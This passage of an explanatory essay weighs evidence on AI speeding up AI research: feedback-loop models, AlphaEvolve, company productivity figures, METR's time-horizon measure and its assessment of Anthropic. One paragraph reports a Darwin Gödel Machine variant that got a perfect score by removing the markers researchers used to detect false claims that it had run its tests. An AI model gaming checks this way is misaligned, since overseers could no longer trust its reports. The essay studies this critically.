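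Copies of the same system may be especially likely to do that. A paper by Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought and a co-author, presented in the forum post *Rebooting the singularity*, replies to sceptics like Thorstad. It assumes by default that the number of AI researchers rises in proportion to the computing power available, adjusted for better algorithms. A commenter objected that running two copies of an AI system isn't like hiring two people, who bring different ideas and training. Davidson's co-author answered with an imaginary engineer called Ava. A company that keeps hiring has to accept ever weaker candidates, whereas every copy of Ava is as good as the original and can learn something new.

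The commenter accepted that a few Avas might do as much as a few good engineers, but thought that a company staffed only by Avas would share all her blind spots. Trammell similarly worries that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. He expects that developers will eventually be able to make AI researchers more varied, since a neural network is easier to change than a brain. Both sides could be right about different numbers of copies, since ten might work almost as well as ten people, but a million might not be much better than a thousand.

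### An estimate for 2026

Cunningham and colleagues put rough numbers into their model. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results on many tests into one score. Algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year, and so have staff and experimental computing power, which gives an *r* of 1. Tripling efficiency raises the score by about seven points. For the loop to sustain itself, a seven-point gain must triple research effort, so each point must raise research effort by at least 15 per cent (compounding continuously). Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so by this estimate Anthropic would have passed the threshold if Opus 4.8 made its research 15 per cent more productive than Opus 4.7 did.

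The actual figure seems to have been lower. Between the launch of Anthropic's coding agent in February 2025 and the release of Opus 4.8, the best Claude score rose by 16 points. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain in research productivity, which the paper considers very likely an overestimate. Even taken at face value, that gain is only about 9 per cent per point. This corresponds to a loop strength of a little under 0.6, enough to more than double the long-run pace of progress but not to sustain an acceleration.

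But 9 per cent is an average over the whole period. If the first eight points had made research only 20 per cent more productive and the next eight had brought the rest of the fourfold gain, each recent point would have added about 15 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect of each point has been rising, though they don't claim it has reached the threshold.

The threshold is just as uncertain, because it depends on how fast algorithms have been improving. The paper lists several estimates of this rate, and the table applies the paper's formula to each, assuming that research effort triples every year.

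| What the estimate covers | Yearly growth in efficiency | Returns to research (*r*) | Gain needed per point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial training, small models | 1.5-fold | 0.4 | 42% |
| Initial training, the largest models | 2.5-fold | 0.8 | 18% |
| Initial training, the paper's choice | 3-fold | 1.0 | 15% |
| All stages of development | 3.5-fold | 1.1 | 13% |
| All stages, a 2026 estimate | 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% |

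Under the highest estimate, 9 per cent per point would be more than enough for a self-sustaining acceleration, which would already have begun, but under the lowest it would be far too little. The growth of research effort matters as much. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used by internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. If total effort has been growing faster than threefold a year while algorithms improved at the usual rate, *r* is lower and the threshold is higher.

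Two of the authors wrote in a July note for METR (2026) that the calibration was "very loose" and meant as a first draft. They found no overwhelming evidence for any of the obstacles they had considered and could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Thorstad's argument and these estimates narrow the question without settling it. Most of the disagreement is about how fast algorithms have improved for a given amount of research, how much more research a better AI system gets done, and whether experiments and coordination limit that research. Thorstad expects the answers to all of these to weigh against acceleration because progress in most technologies has eventually slowed. Davidson and his co-author expect more favorable answers because machine learning has improved so quickly. Few of the figures needed to decide between them are public.

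### Speed-ups that end

Even a loop that passes the threshold might not stay above it. Cunningham and colleagues describe how AI could cause a temporary "growth spurt" if it improves only part of the process. Suppose training a model takes two steps, each using half of the computing power. If AI cuts one step's computing power to a hundredth, the total falls from 100 units to 50.5. Efficiency has nearly doubled, but even eliminating that step would save only another 0.5 units. Progress stalls unless AI can also improve the other step.

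Some improvements have a limit. Software that already gets half of what a chip can deliver can at most double its speed. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with changes that are easy to test, such as making a trained model run faster, and less with designing new kinds of models. An acceleration might therefore be narrow (Chalmers's correlation obstacle), with rapid progress in software and mathematics and much slower progress in work where success is harder to measure.

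Money could keep the process going where software alone cannot. More capable systems bring in more revenue, which pays for more chips and data, which lead to more capable systems. This loop is slower because building chips and data centres takes time. It also depends on people's consent. *The Economist*, cited in the paper, reports that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

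A speed-up that ends could still be very large. At the usual rate of threefold a year, ten years of progress in algorithms would make training about 59,000 times more efficient. If AI researchers made that progress in one year and then ran out of ideas, Thorstad would be right that the growth was not sustained, but the gain would be about 70 points on the paper's scale, more than four times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8. Nobody knows whether the scale is meaningful that far up, or whether such a system would be as far beyond people as people are beyond mice.

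In its abstract, *Rebooting the singularity* distinguishes a weak version of the singularity hypothesis from a strong one, and argues that the weak version is much easier to defend and nearly as worrying for safety. In a METR study from August 2025, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, forecasters considered a still more modest change, in which the growth of effective computing power (chips and algorithms together) would become three times as fast by 2029. The median expert gave this a 20 per cent chance, and the median superforecaster 8 per cent.

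## What AI's part in building AI has shown so far

The experts and superforecasters in METR's 2025 study were guessing about a speed-up that had not yet happened. AI companies have since published figures on the share of their research that AI does, and in autumn 2026 one of them let outsiders examine its internal data.

### Assistance, delegation and a closed loop

AI can contribute to building AI at three levels. The lowest is assistance, where a researcher decides what to try and uses AI to write the code or find errors. The next is delegation, where the researcher sets a task, such as finding out why a training run is unstable, and AI agents do most of the work under supervision. The highest is a closed loop, where AI systems would choose the questions, run the experiments, judge the results and train their successor without people.

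Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) calls the growing delegation of AI development to AI systems "AI R&D automation". AISI's *Technical primer*, from November 2026, says that people often reserve the term "recursive self-improvement" for full automation. Partial delegation can also count if the term covers any system that improves the means of building its successor. An intelligence explosion might not need full automation, as long as the work left to people doesn't hold up the rest for long.

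At any of these degrees, an improvement has to carry over to the next round, for example as a rewritten program or a changed set of trained numbers. Huxiu's *递归自我改进* (2026), a Chinese survey of the field, points out that a model which reaches a better answer by thinking for longer has not improved itself, because the next user gets the same model.

### Programs that search for better programs

Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve in May 2025. It works like the engineer's program in the earlier example, which rearranges a chip at random, except that a language model proposes the changes. People supply a working program, mark the parts that may change, and write a test that scores each version. The model suggests edits, the system runs and scores the resulting programs, and the best ones become the starting points for further edits.

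One resulting program assigns jobs to the computers in Google's data centres and, according to Google, recovered an average of 0.7 per cent of the company's computing power worldwide. Another made a calculation used in training Gemini 23 per cent faster, cutting total training time by 1 per cent. Gemini models had proposed the edits, so AI had slightly improved the means of making its own successor. The last two figures imply that the calculation took up about a twentieth of the training time, so even making it instantaneous would have saved only about 5 per cent.

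Other systems rewrite parts of themselves. The Gödel machine, which Chalmers considered in 2012, was meant to prove that a change to its own program would be beneficial before making it. In 2025, researchers at the University of British Columbia and the company Sakana AI described a Darwin Gödel Machine, which tests each change instead. It is a coding agent that edits the code around its language model, including its tools and the way it works through a problem. Over 80 rounds, its score on real programming problems rose from 20 to 50 per cent.

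The researchers had set the language model, the problems, and the procedure for choosing which version to develop next. They also tried to breed a version that would stop falsely claiming to have run its tests. One version got a perfect score by removing the markers that the researchers used to detect such claims. The machine had improved only its score, and a person had to notice this, which is the difficulty that Noë's remarks about games suggested.

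More recent systems have made larger gains but have similar limits. According to Huxiu, a system called ELITE raised its score on a harder set of programming problems from 60.0 to 85.6 per cent, and another, AIDE², ran by itself for eight days and found seven improvements. Neither changed its underlying model. In an experiment called Self-Rewriting, however, a model with 27 billion adjustable numbers edited those numbers directly. It improved for eight rounds in a row and gained 6.6 percentage points on mathematics problems it had not seen. It also repaired a damaged copy of itself, raising the copy's score on an image test from 7 to 70 per cent. Smaller models that tried to edit themselves either gained nothing or got worse.

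Eight rounds are far short of the dozens in Chalmers's argument, and 6.6 points is a small total. The cost of verification could also become a problem. In a study that Huxiu cites, verification accounted for 74.8 to 93.6 per cent of the cost of self-improvement, so generating ideas more cheaply would save little by itself.

### What the companies count

The simplest measure is the share of code that AI writes. Anthropic said in its June 2026 post *When AI builds itself* that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company accepted in May, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. This share is little evidence of who decided what the code should do. At Google, AI writes over 75 per cent of production code, but Huxiu reports that only 11.9 per cent of proposed changes went through with little human interaction.

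Anthropic also asks its models to speed up a program that trains a small language model on ordinary processors. It estimates that a skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the program four times as fast. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about fifty times as fast in April 2026. The task is real AI engineering, but the model starts with a working program and an exact score, and doesn't have to decide whether the program is worth speeding up.

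In September, Anthropic published an index meant to cover more than code. It estimated that Claude "led" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. Anthropic counts work as "led" by Claude if Claude did it under human supervision, so the index measures delegation. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, which may overstate what Claude did or count too much easy work as research.

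In the same month, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities. Help Net Security reported that people had to step in on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully.

OpenAI's November update, *Research acceleration*, reports how often agents finish tasks on their own. Between March and October, their estimated success rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. The rate also varied by type of work, from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 35 per cent for launching them and 25 per cent for writing the code that runs finished models.

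These are real tasks from OpenAI's own research, which makes them more relevant than a public test. It also makes them hard to compare over time, because researchers choose what to hand over. If they learned between March and October which jobs agents are good at, the success rate would rise even if the agents had stayed the same. The company itself warned about this, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026). (The bias could also run the other way, if researchers hand over harder jobs as they come to trust the agents.)

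### How much faster do the researchers work?

Employees give much higher figures. In informal polls at Anthropic, users of its best internal model said that AI made them about 12 times as productive on average. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

A twelvefold gain across all of a researcher's work is hard to believe. Whatever AI could not speed up would have to fit into about 8 per cent of the original working time, and reading results, waiting for experiments and arguing about what to do next probably take longer than that. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people answered them with little effort and because one person's gain is not the same as the company's. In a May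 review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) had already asked for larger surveys with better framing and finer answer options.

Faster coding may also produce more experiments without producing proportionately more discoveries. Thomas Kwa of METR makes a version of this argument, though he notes that some colleagues disagree. If half of a researcher's time goes on work other than coding, and every project needs both kinds of work in fixed proportions, even instant coding can at most double the number of projects. The gain could be larger if researchers use fast coding in place of careful thought, for instance by trying ten ideas instead of working out which one is best. One Anthropic researcher told METR that this was happening, and that it had turned up very promising directions.

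OpenAI asked its researchers a better question, which was what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median researcher would give up 40 per cent of the team's staff or, in a separate question, 30 per cent of its computing power. Someone who would give up 40 per cent of the staff presumably thinks that 60 people with agents can do as much as 100 without them, which is about two-thirds more output per person. The question is hypothetical and Anthropic polled different people, but estimates seem to be much lower when people have to say what they would give up.

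### Tests by outsiders

The best-known independent measure is METR's time horizon. METR times skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and gives a model the same tasks. The model generally succeeds less often on tasks that take people longer. METR fits a curve to the results to find the task length at which the model would succeed half the time. The horizon expresses a task's difficulty as the time people need to do it, not the time the model spends on it.

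By this measure, GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, had a horizon of about three and a half minutes. Claude Opus 4.5 reached about 4 hours and 49 minutes in late 2025, and Opus 4.6 about 12 hours in February 2026. METR originally estimated that the horizon doubled every seven months. In January 2026, using a revised set of tasks, it estimated that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024.

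The choice of a 50 per cent success rate matters a great deal. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported that Opus 4.5's horizon at 80 per cent was only 27 minutes. An engineer can use an agent that fails half the time if its failures are easy to spot. But in a closed loop nobody would be there to catch them, and a run of ten steps, each with a 50 per cent chance of success, would succeed only about once in a thousand attempts.

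METR then ran out of long tasks. When a model succeeds at nearly everything in the collection, METR has to extend the curve beyond the data, and one or two results can change the estimated horizon by hours. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* explains that longer tasks are expensive to build and check. METR reported only that Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, and it called any estimate above that unreliable. The measure therefore stopped working in spring 2026, when evidence of further acceleration would have been most informative.

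Even a perfect time horizon would not measure how well a machine chooses a research question. Kirgis and colleagues came closer to measuring this in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two papers written for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The papers were unpublished, so the agents could not have learned the answers from them. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did no better on the one paper where the researchers tried it.

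The result comes from only two papers, and the judges had their own answers to compare with. Still, it fits OpenAI's figures, in which agents do well on some kinds of work and badly on others. It also fits what Jaeger would expect, since the agents could do the programming but could not produce research that experts would accept. The result doesn't show whether the missing skill requires a living thing or only more training.

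### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, contains the most direct evidence about the pace of progress. METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, including test scores for unreleased models, and interviewed about fifteen employees. METR took no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

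METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said it would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. METR based this partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, where the company's scores had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

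The confidence interval covers only some of the uncertainty. Bot Mutiny reports that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR did the analysis, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. The drop may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, so that part of the rise was catching up, or because its rivals tune their models more closely to the tests.

The philosopher Toby Ord objected that Mythos came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-off jump. Suppose scores normally rise by 10 points a year, and one unusually large model adds another 4. Scores rise by 14 points that year, 40 per cent faster than usual, but by 10 again the next. Luisa Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Ord got a speed-up of about 1.4 after allowing for such a jump. She also reports that the economist Karthik Tadepalli expected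 to cast doubt on METR's result, but was convinced by it after testing it against public data.

METR guessed that about 80 per cent of the acceleration came from AI. If progress is now twice as fast, people without the extra help would be working at 1.2 times the old pace, and AI raises that by about two-thirds. METR was confident that faster growth in training computing power was not the cause, but it thought factors other than AI had played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began. A new training method or a better set of data could have started it. Rodriguez says that such causes can't explain why it has lasted, though a year is not very long for a good new method to keep producing gains.

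Outsiders can't test the 80 per cent figure, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed that AI was speeding up its research but said it was hard to say by how much. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended the redactions, arguing that the details were commercially sensitive and might show other developers how to go faster. That is a reasonable motive, but it means readers have to rely on METR's judgement instead of checking its evidence. METR has a good reputation and no obvious interest in exaggerating, so its judgement deserves some weight, though less than data that anyone could check.

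### Whether the pace keeps climbing

In Cunningham and colleagues' model, even a feedback loop that cannot sustain itself can double the pace of progress. A doubling is therefore not yet an explosion, which would require the speed-up itself to keep growing.

In September, the evidence seemed to be against an intelligence explosion. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 found no sustained doubling of the company's pace attributable to AI. Ramez Naam had doubted in the days of IBM's Watson that developers were heading towards general AI. In his essay *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?*, he argued that the rate of progress had not kept climbing, and that the performance of OpenAI's models had stayed flat on the company's real research tasks.

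OpenAI's November figures count against the second part of that argument, since the agents' success rates on such tasks at least doubled between March and October. But Naam's main point seems better supported by the results for OpenAI's models as a whole. On the company's internal version of the Epoch index, the models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with 14 a year in Epoch's own figures since late 2024, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). That is only 17 per cent faster, and the two indexes may not match exactly.

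Infobae reports that OpenAI's researchers were using agents for 11 times as many hours in October as in May. If research had increased by the same factor, the index should eventually show it, though the delay between research and a finished model could hide some of the effect for now. Much of the extra work may also have been worth little, since some of the researchers complained that agents produced "slop" that people had to check closely.

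The case for a climbing rate rests mostly on models that the public hasn't seen. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that somebody who looked only at released models could see a single step up at Mythos and otherwise the same rate as before. Anthropic's newer internal models make that reading harder to defend. They also explain much of the apparent rise in the estimates for Anthropic, which look like a steady climb if one lists them by date:

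| Source of the estimate | Anthropic's pace compared with its earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's public risk report, August | Less than 2 times |
| Opus 5.5 system card, September | At least 1.5 times |
| Haiku 5.5 system card | 1.7 times |
| METR, with unreleased models, November | 1.9 times |
| METR, with all developers' models | 1.4 times |
| Ord, allowing for a jump at Mythos | 1.4 times |

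METR's figure is higher than the one for Haiku 5.5 because METR included the unreleased models, Infobae reports. In August, the company's private risk report had already put the central estimate just under two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the report's leading indicators, according to Brinsa (2026) in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. METR concluded that the public version had understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. The increase from 1.5 to 1.9 therefore reflects more data, and perhaps more candour, at least as much as a rise in the pace itself within three months.

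Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at two years of progress in one. Beyond that, the company plans to tighten security and monitor its own AI development more closely. Rodriguez says the company acknowledged crossing the threshold in its latest filing for a stock-market listing, based on its current pace and what it expects from its next models. If so, September's finding of no sustained doubling no longer reflects Anthropic's view. Still, nobody has shown the speed-up growing from one generation of models to the next.

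METR saw no evidence that a shortage of computing power, data or new methods would stop progress over the next 12 months. It added that it was not confident and that its understanding of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the work. Thorstad would point out that few technologies show their limits a year ahead. But anyone who was sure in early 2026 that AI was adding little to AI research has had to reconsider. Mowshowitz notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year and has since said he was seriously wrong.

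### Who has the ideas and who gives the orders

Most of the acceleration so far appears to come from assistance. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI mainly helped people with their research and made few fully autonomous contributions, though METR saw signs that these would soon matter more. Delegation is growing quickly, if Anthropic's 26 per cent and OpenAI's success rates are roughly right. There is no public evidence of a closed loop. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the research organisation RAND, found that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors.

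OpenAI asked its researchers who had thought of the main ideas behind two recent models. For GPT-6 Astra, from September, those who worked on the initial training credited all of the central ideas to people. For GPT-6.2 Astra, which followed on 18 November, some of them said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights, and another said that the main idea was his own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers on later training and safety monitoring still named only ideas that came from people. These accounts rely on a few people's memories, and Infobae does not mention anyone checking them against the records.

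OpenAI also decided that GPT-6.2 Astra was its first released model to reach the "High" level for AI self-improvement, according to the system card that Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The 2025 edition of the company's safety framework defined that level as help equal to giving every researcher a capable mid-career engineer. The next level, "Critical", covers self-improvement without people.

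No machine in these cases set out to improve AI on its own initiative. A person wrote AlphaEvolve's scoring test, and a person gave Codex the problem to discuss. So the claim that machines only respond to commands fits the record reasonably well, as long as "command" is defined as broadly as it had to be for the mathematical proofs. But the record contradicts the sceptic's next step, that such machines cannot take part in improving themselves, since Gemini helped to shorten Gemini's training because Google's engineers asked for faster code.

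The commands are also getting less specific. Each of Lovelace's operation cards specified a single arithmetic operation. A researcher who gives an agent a day's work lets it choose most of the steps, and one who asks Codex why a training method isn't working also leaves part of the diagnosis to it. People still decide which questions to pursue and which results to believe. Several OpenAI researchers think they are still better at this than the agents, though one of them had no confidence that this would last long.
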